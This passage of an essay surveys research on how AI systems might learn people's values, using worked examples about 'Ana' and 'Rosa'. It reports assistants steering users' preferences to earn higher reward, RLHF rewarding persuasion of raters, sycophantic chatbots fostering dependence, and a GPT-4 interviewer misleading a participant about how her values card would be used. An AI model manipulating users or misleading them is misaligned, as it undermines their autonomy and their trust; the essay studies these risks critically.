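In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the brain's reward signals, such as pleasure or disgust, are evidence about a person's values rather than the values themselves. On their account, people revise their beliefs about their own values in light of this evidence, much as they revise beliefs about anything else.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she values her work for its own sake. She comes home from a shift feeling pleased. She would feel this way after 80 percent of shifts if she valued the work and after 20 percent if she didn't, so the chance rises to 80 percent. Then she remembers that her manager praised her that afternoon. After praise, she would feel pleased 90 percent of the time if she valued the work and 80 percent if she didn't. The chance is then only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about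 53 percent, because praise would probably please her either way. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush the same way, as a sign that something has interfered with the evidence.

"Values Are Real Like Harry Potter" addresses what this evidence is about by comparing a person's values to Harry Potter. Readers can learn about him because the books portray him consistently, although no such boy exists. On this view, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set would compactly explain many of her reward signals. The paper accepts that people's signals might not fit any such pattern.

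The theory also suggests how to distinguish two of the readings of Ana's Fridays. If she had always felt low after overtime and only noticed it that winter, her beliefs about her values changed, but if she had felt fine after overtime until the fall, her values themselves changed. Her calendar can't show which happened, but a diary might if it recorded how she felt after overtime.

De Font-Reaulx (2026) puts a similar idea into mathematical form in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk given in May. A hidden quantity θ determines what he calls *basic value*, which the mind tries to obtain but never observes. Ana is therefore in the same position as the robot in the original assistance game. Her estimate will approach the truth if her model of the evidence is right and her signals are not systematically misleading. A signal that responds to sugar when her basic value is healthy eating may keep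 her estimate from ever reaching the truth.

On these theories, Ana can discover something about herself through reflection, and she can be wrong about it. That brings them closer to Sandel's view than the assistive bandit is. But Rosa grew up feeling proud when she obeyed and ashamed when she didn't, so the values that best account for her feelings may include obedience. Someone might reply that her upbringing interfered with her feelings, as a drug would. Her upbringing also gave her most of her other values, though, so these theories need a way to decide which parts of it count as interference.

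A commenter on the Harry Potter post raised a similar problem about a child who learns from his friends to feel good about dutiful work. Another commenter argued that people call a drug's effect a distortion mainly when they dislike the thought of themselves pursuing it, since others just say they like the drug. If so, a person's judgement about what she wants to be affects which feelings she counts as evidence.

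### What people would want on reflection

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed that a powerful AI should act on people's *extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The proposal resembles Railton's use of an idealized adviser, but a machine would have to work out the advice.

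This is a sensible aim for simple mistakes. If Ana books a flight to visit her father on the wrong date, we don't need a theory of the self to know what she would want on reflection. Cases where reflection would change what she cares about are harder. If Ana had a reward function stored in her head, the machine could give her more information and check that the function stayed the same, but then it could just read the function and skip the extrapolation. If she has no such function, the result of the extrapolation is supposed to define her values, so there is nothing independent to check it against.

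The machine also has to distinguish insight from manipulation. A memoir might contain no false statements but convince most of its readers, including Ana if she read it, that they owe their parents nothing. The definition seems to require that she read it, since someone with full information would have. Afterwards she would say it had given her an insight, but now she would say it had talked her out of something important. The book's truthfulness doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about what to care about.

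Ana could choose the procedure for extrapolating her values, but her views about which procedures to trust may conflict, and some may be badly informed. If the machine improves those views first, it needs a procedure for doing that, and the same problem arises again. The doubts about Ana-Plus also apply, because the result might be so unlike Ana that she could not understand its reasons. For example, the machine might predict that after the equivalent of ten thousand years of thought, she would want something no human language has a word for.

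### Learning what named values mean

Some recent work keeps values separate and labels them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of names, such as "efficiency" and "sustainability", that somebody has already drawn up. Their method then learns two things:

- *What each value means in a particular setting.* People compare pairs of options by one value at a time, for example by saying how much more sustainable one route is than another. A neural network learns to score options by that value.
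- *How much each value matters to a particular person.* Inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights that best explain the person's choices.

In one of their examples, a short route through a city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though the city route is more efficient. An observer who knew only her choice might easily conclude, wrongly, that she cares more about sustainability than efficiency.

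Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people whose true weights they knew. In the first test, firefighters balanced professionalism against saving as many lives as possible. The method recovered their weights almost exactly and predicted more than 99 percent of their preferences between pairs of action sequences.

The second test used a road network based on part of Shanghai, with drivers who cared to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly, apart from ties, but sometimes got their values wrong. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Driving on faster roads also used less fuel, so a driver in a hurry chose much the same routes as one who cared about the environment.

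Ana's Saturday shifts raise the same difficulty, because each one both earns her money and helps pay for the nurse. Adding the label "care for her father" to the list makes the right answer available, but the system can select it only with evidence that separates the two motives. That evidence might be whether she still works Saturdays in a month when her brother pays for the nurse, or her answer to a direct question.

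The method also assumes that everybody means roughly the same thing by each label. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in a multicultural society, and it may not hold even within a family. Ana may think loyalty means being there on Fridays, while her brother thinks it means sending money. They add that their weights put all values on one level, and that a fixed dataset cannot capture how values change over time. They haven't yet tested this version of the method on real people.

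### What engineers can and cannot repair

Engineers can drop the assumption that people know what they want, as Chan and colleagues did, and the assumption that people rank every pair of options. One method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend gives each option a range of utilities. If Lisbon is worth between 4 and 8 to Ana and staying is worth between 5 and 7, an assistant can leave the two unranked and ask her. A single score for each would force the assistant to rank them or treat them as equal. Engineers can also score loyalty and income separately, and record that she wants one thing for the sake of another. But a richer model allows more explanations of the same calendar, so all these changes require more evidence about Ana or more assumptions.

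Letting θ change over time only partly repairs the assumption that values are fixed. The designer has to limit how fast θ can change, because otherwise the model could treat every lapse as a change in values. With such a limit, the model could detect that Rosa's values changed around the time she left her marriage, or that a man's values changed around the time he joined a strict sect. But the weights before and after the change would not show whether either of them had learned something or had been misled.

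A designer could add another function that scores the changes, counting a move away from obedience, but not towards it, as an improvement. The system could then treat Rosa and the recruit differently. But to write the function, the designer would have to decide whether obedience is worth valuing, which is what Rosa was trying to work out. If the system learned the function from Rosa's judgements, it would learn one answer before she left and another afterwards, and would still need a basis for choosing between them.

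## How can a system tell a discovery from its own influence?

No software was influencing Rosa when she changed her mind about obedience, but an assistant that manages a person's calendar can change the values it is trying to learn. Suppose Ana's assistant reminds her every Thursday how much the overtime pays and never mentions her father. After a year she may want the overtime, and the assistant can then satisfy her as easily as if she had always wanted it. Its log would show her accepting more of its suggestions, just as it would if she had discovered that she loves her work.

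### Rewards that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this problem. Their model, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has five parts:

- the situations s that the world can be in
- the *cognitive states* θ that the person can be in, including any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect her judgements
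- the actions a that the system can take
- the probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) that an action leads to a given new situation and new cognitive state
- a reward function R for each cognitive state θ

The system's actions can change θ, which they could not do in the original assistance game, and the same evening can get a different score under each θ. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best under every cognitive state the person could reach. Someone then has to decide which of those states the system should use to judge its actions.

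Suppose the assistant can fill Ana's next ten Fridays with dinners or with overtime, and is persuasive enough that whatever she does one Friday becomes what she cares about most by the next. At the start, she cares most about home.

| | Dinner | Overtime |
|---|---|---|
| Home-minded Ana's score | 8 | 2 |
| Work-minded Ana's score | 3 | 10 |

If the assistant scores each evening by the preferences Ana has that evening, ten dinners are worth 80. Ten shifts are worth 92, with 2 for the first, which she dislikes, and 10 for each of the other nine. So the assistant makes her work-minded. Steering her gives a higher total over any period of five weeks or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two cognitive states and a change that cannot be undone. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's average score afterward would be higher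 than the best average without it.

The total of 92 also combines scores from two different Anas, which is a problem because the unit of utility is arbitrary. We could halve all of work-minded Ana's scores without altering her preferences. Ten shifts would then be worth 47, and the assistant would not change her. Whether the assistant changes Ana therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

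### Which Ana should the assistant please?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages influence the person might object to or prevents change that might be good for her.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ana's on each Friday | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Ana's at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
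| Initial reward | Ana's at the start | Holds her to views she might outgrow |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | Cannot help her do better than that |
| Constrained real-time | Ana's on each Friday, but the assistant must not alter how they develop | Rules out good influence too |
| Myopic | Ana's now, with no planning ahead | Allows influence that pays off at once |
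| Privileged | Those of one Ana chosen as the best judge | Somebody has to choose her |
| ParetoUD | Those of every Ana she could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues say that learning from human feedback comes close to the final-reward objective because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get higher ratings by persuading the raters.

An assistant can also do harm by staying loyal to what someone wanted at the start. The initial-reward objective carries this risk, although it looks safer because the assistant gets no credit for pleasing a later Ana. If the assistant learned her preferences during the forty weeks of overtime, it would keep booking shifts after her father's fall and talk her out of her new concern for him. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it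 won't make him happy. His assistant pushes him into it, and he hates the life.

Planning only one step ahead would protect Ana, because a first shift scores 2 and a dinner scores 8, but it would not protect people from clickbait. People enjoy clickbait at once but trust the site less later, so a system that planned further ahead would avoid it.

ParetoUD allows a policy only if every person Ana could become would rate it at least as highly as having no assistant. Suppose that without the assistant, she would spend five Fridays at dinner and five at work. Home-minded Ana scores that at 50, and work-minded Ana scores it at 65. A sixth dinner would raise the first score to 56 but lower the second to 58, so the assistant may not book it. It could still ask her employer for a better hourly rate, which both versions of her would welcome.

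The same numbers could describe Rosa if we replace home-minded Ana with an obedient Rosa and work-minded Ana with an independent one. Many people who would object to the assistant's influence on Ana would welcome the same influence on Rosa. Carroll and colleagues also find that retelling one of their examples, with the mathematics unchanged, can make the influence look desirable. The model shows when a system has an incentive to change someone, but not whether the change would be good.

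### What researchers have measured

Social media companies have long ranked posts by predicting what people will engage with. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of ranking with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the latest tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger and hostility towards the other political side.

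When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, users saw fewer attacks on their own side but about as many on the other side. The audit covered a single point in time, so it shows a gap between what people click on and what they say they want, but it can't show whether either changed.

Experiments with chatbots show change mostly in people's opinions about particular cases. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more than human advisers did. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. On seven-point scales, those who got the flattering one rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They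 also trusted their chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. These results don't show that they valued their friends less, since a person can care about a friendship as much as ever and be wrong about who damaged it.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate persuasion. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a harsher view of acts they had rated below 5 and a milder view of acts they had rated above 5. On average, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people had not discussed in moral terms hardly changed.

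The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also infer, indirectly, that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants found the persuasive chatbot as convincing as a neutral one. Despite its title, the study measured only verdicts on a few acts, and someone who becomes more lenient about one manager may care about fairness as much as before.

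*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring values. The researchers asked 200 Americans to advise strangers on dilemmas much like Ana's, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. Before giving advice, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything or promote any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary. All 200 then filled in one of Schwartz's value questionnaires.

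People who had talked to a model put more weight on personal interests relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, mainly because they gave more importance to values like achievement. How highly they rated the AI did not predict who had shifted. The difference was gone by the next task, which they did without AI. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time spent thinking may explain some of the difference. Rahman and colleagues seem to have found a change in which values were on people's minds, while the values themselves probably stayed the same. But if Ana accepted the Lisbon job before the change faded, it could determine where she lives for years.

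A change that looks like influence may sometimes be learning. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70 percent of the AI group said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who talked to a stranger. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily. The share who would take personal issues to an AI rose from 25 to 32 percent, and the share who would take them to a human fell from 82 to 77 percent. These preferences barely changed among participants told to discuss impersonal topics.

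In the short experiments, people also found the AI more supportive than they had expected. So they may have learned a fact about AI while their values stayed the same, as in the economist's account of Ana's Fridays. Or a month of sympathetic replies may have made them care less about confiding in other people. In the longer study, people whose AI validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose an AI at the end, which fits both explanations. Shi and colleagues recorded what people said they would do, but did not track whom they actually turned to.

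### Four tests for a change of values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference-based models tend to treat every change in a person's preferences as equally valid, because they don't represent the reasons for the change. It calls for systems that can distinguish changes a person would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. People have proposed several ways to do this, and each has counterexamples.

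One test is to ask whether the person's earlier self would agree to the influence. This would protect Ana, whose earlier, home-minded self would never agree to a year of nudges towards overtime. But while Rosa still believed in obedience, she would have refused any help in questioning it, and Derek's earlier self approved of the plan that made him miserable.

Asking the later self would let Rosa change, but it would also permit what happens to Alice, another of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. She ends up eating fast food without guilt, and approves of the outcome because the assistant has removed her reason to object. The people who trusted the flattering chatbot more are a milder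 case. If an experience is transformative in Paul's sense, Ana might be glad afterwards whichever life the assistant had picked.

Edelman and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't rely on approval at either time. A new value may be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. Ana's turn to the dinners passes because she had been overlooking that her father eats alone. But if the assistant later points out, truthfully, that she has been neglecting her pension and a talent she once cared about, and she returns to overtime, that change also corrects an omission. Both changes pass, so the test can't determine which life is better. A manipulator can also use the test by choosing which true omissions to mention. Edelman and colleagues also suggest looking for a broader value that explains when each of two conflicting values should come first. That would help Ana if she could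 find one, though they describe their general approach as still mostly theoretical.

The last test is whether anyone put hidden pressure on the person. Rahman and colleagues' participants pass it because nobody was trying to change their priorities, but their priorities changed anyway. Hidden pressure can also lead someone to the truth. Suppose Ana's brother secretly cancels his own visits so that she has to see what their father's evenings are like. He has manipulated her, and she may resent it, but she learns what the evenings are really like.

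Requiring a change to pass every test would stop most manipulation, but it would also have blocked Rosa's change, because her earlier self would have said no to it.

### Governing how preferences form

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that AI systems cannot avoid shaping preferences, and proposes to govern how they do it. Its model tracks a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, and divides the preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The system tries to improve her well-being within five limits:

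- *Inner coherence*: these layers should not conflict too much.
- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end of the period, she should not wish that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence*: the system may move her preferences only so far and so fast.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it must not worsen factual errors that affect what she wants.
- *Empowerment*: when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

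The third limit compares her expected preferences with those she would have under some baseline, such as no assistant, and adds up the differences:

Σ distance(preferences with the system, preferences under the baseline) ≤ B

Suppose Ana's concern for her career would stay at 4 out of 10 without the assistant, but rises to 4.5, 5 and 5.5 over three months with it. The differences from 4 add up to 3. If the budget B is 2, the assistant has exceeded it.

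Together, these limits are better than any of the four tests alone. Reflective endorsement has the same flaw as asking the later self, but an influence budget restricts how far a system can go in producing a later self who approves. But the budget measures only the size of a change, so news of her father's fall and a year of flattery would count the same if they moved Ana's preferences equally far.

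A more basic objection is that the proposal gives the system a part in forming the person. If Ana's commitments to her work and her father conflict more than the permitted level, the assistant has to reduce the conflict. It could help her to work less or to care less about her father, and either would make her more coherent. *Constructive Alignment* discusses someone who earns money to support a family and finds that the extra work harms family life. It suggests revising the goal of earning, which is reasonable when the money is only a means to an end. It gives less guidance if Ana also loves her work for its own sake. Similarly, an assistant could restore Rosa's coherence by quieting her doubts.

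The paper accepts that its limits are normative choices. It also accepts that how people would develop without intervention is an inadequate baseline when that path involves addiction or discrimination, and that a system may then have to intervene. Whoever picks the baseline and the budget is then deciding what kind of person the system should help the user become.

Defenders can reply that the assistant will influence Ana whether or not anyone measures it. This is a strong argument for measuring and capping that influence, but a much weaker one for letting the assistant decide which of her commitments should give way.

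### A standard without an instrument

If values are just preferences, home-minded Ana and work-minded Ana want different things and neither is mistaken. The idea that people discover their values adds a standard for judging whether a change is right or wrong. For Sandel, a change can bring Ana closer to who she is or take her further from it. For Taylor, it can help her see what is worth caring about or keep her from seeing it.

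On either view, influence and discovery can happen together. If the assistant tells Ana that her father eats alone on Fridays, it influences her, and she may discover something as a result. A company could measure its assistant's influence by giving it to a random half of its users and comparing them with the rest. But that would show only how much the assistant changed people, and a skilled manipulator might change them as much as a wise friend would.

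Steering can also change Sandel's standard. After five years of it, Ana's career might really have become part of who she is, and she would find it when she reflected. Sandel could point to her much longer history with her father, but Rosa's history of obedience was long too. Taylor's standard does not change with the person, but nobody has a way to measure it, and people disagree about what it requires.

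If Ana has discovered an attachment she already had, it should have left traces from before the assistant arrived, perhaps in a diary. If her old diaries never mention ambition, her sudden love of overtime deserves suspicion. But a lack of traces is weaker evidence than their presence. Callard's music student, for example, had no earlier love of symphonies, and she was not being manipulated.

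## Can a system learn values by asking for reasons?

Ana's assistant could ask her why she wants the overtime instead of searching her diaries. She might mention things that aren't in her calendar, such as her father's empty evenings or a colleague she wants to impress. Several research groups have built systems that collect reasons like these, partly because they distrust the quick comparisons that companies use to train their models.

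There are some grounds for distrusting the preferences and reasons people give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people who rate AI answers often have no opinion until someone asks for one. Removing the least consistent raters from their data reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when their choices are switched. Fifty people picked the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice, but sometimes the page showed them the answer they had rejected. They missed 91 percent of the 200 switches. Wu suggests, among other remedies, having people state their criteria before they choose.

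### From a slogan to a values card

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents a method called *Moral Graph Elicitation*. Following Taylor's work on strong evaluation, the paper defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs one that is open, and wants one where they can talk intimately. Only the second criterion is a value, because it expresses what she cares about in the friendship.

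To make this definition usable, the researchers record what a person pays attention to when she chooses. "Family" could mean almost anything, but when Ana decides what to do on a Friday, she may look for signs that her father is hiding pain, or for chances to hear his old stories. The researchers call these criteria *attentional policies* and keep the ones she considers part of living well. A value is a set of these policies that she often uses together in one kind of choice. A *values card* lists the set under a title and a short summary. Two people who both say they value honesty may have different cards, because one pays attention to how strong the evidence is and the other to whether the words feel true to herself.

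GPT-4, an OpenAI model, conducts the interview:

1. It shows the participant a difficult question that someone might put to ChatGPT, and asks what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.
2. If she answers with a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule protects. It may also ask about a time when she lived by the value, or about someone she admires for it.
3. It checks that what she attends to matters to her for its own sake.
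4. It drafts a card. If an earlier participant's card seems to express the same value, she sees that card instead.
5. She says whether the card fits, and can ask for changes.

### Which value is wiser?

The cards alone don't establish which value should come first, so Klingefjord and colleagues ask which is *wiser* in a given context. For Ana, one value is wiser than another if, once she has learned to choose by the first, she no longer needs the second in that context. The first might clarify what mattered about the second, or balance it with her other concerns. Suppose Ana used to decide about Fridays by looking for ways to be useful to her family, and now looks for ways to keep her father company. If company was the most useful thing she could give him, she no longer needs the old value on Fridays, though she may still need it in other contexts, such as when the nurse's bill arrives.

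People find it hard to judge in the abstract whether moving from one value to another makes someone wiser, so GPT-4 writes short stories about imaginary people who make such a move and explain what they learned. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. In a case about a boy who refuses to do his homework, participants agreed that someone who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, since both values aim at a sense of achievement. They did not rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family life.

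If most participants agree about a story, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one and label it with the context. These arrows make up the *moral graph*. To find the winning values, the researchers use PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. It passes each value's support along its arrows. Suppose participants judge value D wiser than A, B and C, and value E wiser than D. D has three arrows pointing to it and E has one. With PageRank's usual settings, if A, B and C score 1 each, D scores 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55 and E scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02, so E wins despite having fewer arrows.

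This can help when only a few people understand something well, because others can support it indirectly. It also means a single arrow can have a large effect. Without the arrow from D, E would have scored 1, so one persuasive story can move a value from the bottom of the graph to the top.

### What 500 Americans thought of it

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three cases: a Christian girl considering an abortion, the boy who wouldn't do his homework, or a question about which weapons the rioters of January 6, 2021 used. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97 percent arrived at a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the judgements of wisdom formed only one small cycle.

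Afterwards, 89.1 percent said the process represented them well. The researchers also showed people where their card had ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89 percent thought its position was fair. About three-quarters said they had gained respect for other participants. The researchers also ran a process in which people vote on each other's written statements, using similar samples of 300, and it scored lower on the follow-up questions.

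In the abortion case, the researchers looked separately at 60 interviews with people who had had an abortion or considered one. Their most common card, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the ranking as more judgements came in, although nobody had told the system whose experience was relevant. With a simple vote count, the card would have fallen slightly.

These are good results for a public process on divisive questions. But Klingefjord and colleagues go too far when they cite the 89 percent figure as evidence that people endorsed the winning values over their own. A voter can think an election was fair and still think the wrong candidate won. The trial also produced only the graph, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on these values would give the girl better advice.

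### A reward model made from a conversation

Moral Graph Elicitation combines many people's values into one graph. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, wanted a separate reward model for each person. In their first study, 21 people decided what counted as respectful behaviour in a simple computer game, in which characters pick apples and collect rubbish on a grid of four orchards with different owners. Each participant talked to a language model for about 16 minutes:

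1. The system sorted recorded games into groups of similar ones and showed the participant a typical example from each.
2. She said whether the character was behaving respectfully, and why.
3. The language model guessed which features she was relying on and suggested others she might consider. She explained which of them mattered to her, and could go back and revise her earlier answers.
4. The system then looked for the game it was least sure about and asked her to explain that one too.

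The system measured its uncertainty about a game as U = 1 − |p − q|, where p is the probability it gave to "respectful" and q the probability it gave to "disrespectful". A game with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the system would ask about it before a game with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, whose uncertainty is 0.1. The finished reward model is the language model with the whole conversation in its context. It labels each new game with whichever word it gives the higher probability.

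In a second study, nine people used the system to decide whom a driverless car should put at risk in an unavoidable accident. Blair and colleagues compared the system with a version that collected explanations without the reflective dialogue, and with ordinary neural networks trained on 30 labelled examples per person. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted people's labels. The figures for the first study give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful games.

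| Method | Respect in the apple game | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Best network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Best network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. It did best in the apple game, where people disagreed a lot about respect. One participant cared only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. In the driverless-car study, where people agreed more, an ordinary network trained on enough labels was clearly better than the dialogue.

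The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the dialogue, because participants labelled the test games after talking to the system. In interviews, several said that its suggestions had changed their idea of respect, and Blair and colleagues report that the suggestions "actively shaped" people's definitions. Suppose the system suggests that a respectful character collects rubbish before picking apples, and a participant adopts the idea. Her labels will then follow it, and only the version of the reward model that has the transcript can predict this. Some of the nine-point gain in the first study may therefore come from predicting changes that the system caused.

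*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on how reflective questions affect people's later behaviour. In groups of three, 1,173 Americans discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they actually knew, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups had better discussions than the writing groups, by 0.27 standard deviations, and than the video groups, by 0.31. For example, they gave better-developed arguments and showed more respect for counterarguments.

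Gemma, a language model, both ran the reflection and graded the discussions, so participants might have picked up habits that Gemma rates highly. The researchers' checks against another model and human readers make this less of a worry. People who used the chatbot also tended to change their opinions right after talking to it, while the others changed theirs after the group discussion. So guided reflection has an effect that solitary writing does not, but the experiment doesn't show whether people's new opinions expressed their values more accurately than the old ones.

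### The case for thick models of value

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman later joined a larger group to argue for *thick models of value*, which include some account of what values are and how they relate to each other. Edelman and colleagues think preferences fail because a ranking mixes values with everything else that affects choice. Economists can discard preferences that come from addiction or bad information, but to tell which ones to discard, they need some idea of what is good for people. They need that idea even to decide what to ask. To find out whether Ana values integrity, a researcher might ask her to choose between telling the truth and being kind, but only someone who already understands integrity would know that this question is relevant.

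Edelman and colleagues are almost as critical of companies that simply write values down. Suppose a company tells its model to be helpful, and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. Each is helpful in some sense. If the model chooses badly, engineers can't easily tell which word it misunderstood, or predict what else will change if they add "but be safe". This objection is stronger against a one-line principle than against a long document with reasons and examples. Edelman and colleagues exempt law, which comes with precedents and rules of interpretation.

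They describe four ways to limit what counts as a value:

- *By topic or format.* The values card does this when it leaves out merely instrumental criteria.
- *By connection to practice.* A rule counts as a social norm only if a community really accepts it, and a value counts only if people have relied on it in facing a moral situation or justifying what they did.
- *By fitness.* Honesty might qualify because it stays useful across many people and situations, and a principle might qualify because nobody could reasonably reject it.
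- *By improvement.* A new value must correct or extend an older one.

Rosa's belief in obedience would pass the first two tests, because she thought that attending to her husband's wishes was part of living well and everyone she knew accepted the rule. She could challenge it only under the third or fourth, by arguing that her daughter could reasonably reject it or that it overlooks something important. Those tests would help her most, but people would also disagree most about how to apply them.

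Edelman and colleagues admit that few working systems follow this largely theoretical approach. They also leave open how anyone could reliably distinguish an AI that helps a person think about her values from one that subtly manipulates her.

### Does the interviewer supply the answer?

One of their objections to written values is that a system can treat its own suggestions as proof of what a user values, when the user has merely accepted them. Interviews have the same problem. Klingefjord and colleagues published the transcript of an interview with a Christian woman who began by writing that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she described a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said she had been scared and "did not fully consider the full outcome of my actions". The chatbot summarised this as a habit of reflecting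 on full outcomes, which is nearly the opposite. It later asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agreed in almost the same words.

The chatbot then offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She said this was exactly right for Christians, but that encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith would violate hers. The chatbot told her that the card would affect only how ChatGPT treated her. This was misleading, because the researchers collect cards to guide a model that talks to everyone. She still said no. The chatbot repeated its assurance and asked again, and she accepted the card "only with fellow Christians".

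This is one conversation with a model that is now old. The interview also drew out things her opening slogan had not shown, such as her fear and her wish to consider other people's feelings. She was also capable of objecting. A newer model would probably summarise her more accurately, but it might also be better at wording suggestions she would accept.

Other research shows how easily such wording can pass from a chatbot to a person. Rahman and colleagues studied advice about dilemmas, comparing what each participant wrote with the chatbot messages they had received and with those from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The share of participants' words that also appeared in the chatbot's messages was five to seven percentage points higher for their own conversations. What they wrote was also closer in meaning to those conversations, so they had taken up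 ideas as well as vocabulary.

But people don't accept every suggestion. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a chatbot gave 336 people accurate facts about American defence spending, framed in terms of either pacifism or economic conservatism. People tended to move towards the chatbot's position when the framing matched their values, and away from it when the framing clashed with them. This suggests that an interviewer could not easily persuade Ana that she has never cared about her father. But if she really goes to dinner for the company, the suggestion that she goes out of duty is close to what she already believes, and would be harder for her to notice.

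Klingefjord and colleagues reply that values cards are fairly hard to fabricate, because people know what to attend to only if they have lived by a value. They also found that people whose first messages were highly ideological felt as well represented as everyone else. The first reply works well against political slogans but less well against a language model, which can produce a convincing list of things to attend to for almost any value. The researchers accept that GPT-4's biases may affect the stories about wisdom and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They hope to use participants' own stories instead. In the meantime, they could show half the participants each story in reverse. If people also agreed that someone who moved from curiosity to discipline had become wiser, they would be responding to the storytelling.

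Blair and colleagues, who think people form preferences by reflecting, could instead reply that a suggestion that helps someone reflect is part of how she forms her preference. That is reasonable if Ana would reach much the same view with any competent interviewer. But if one company's chatbot would lead her to value duty and another's would lead her to value companionship, she ought to know this before either chatbot acts on her answer.

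### Fluent reasons and satisfied participants

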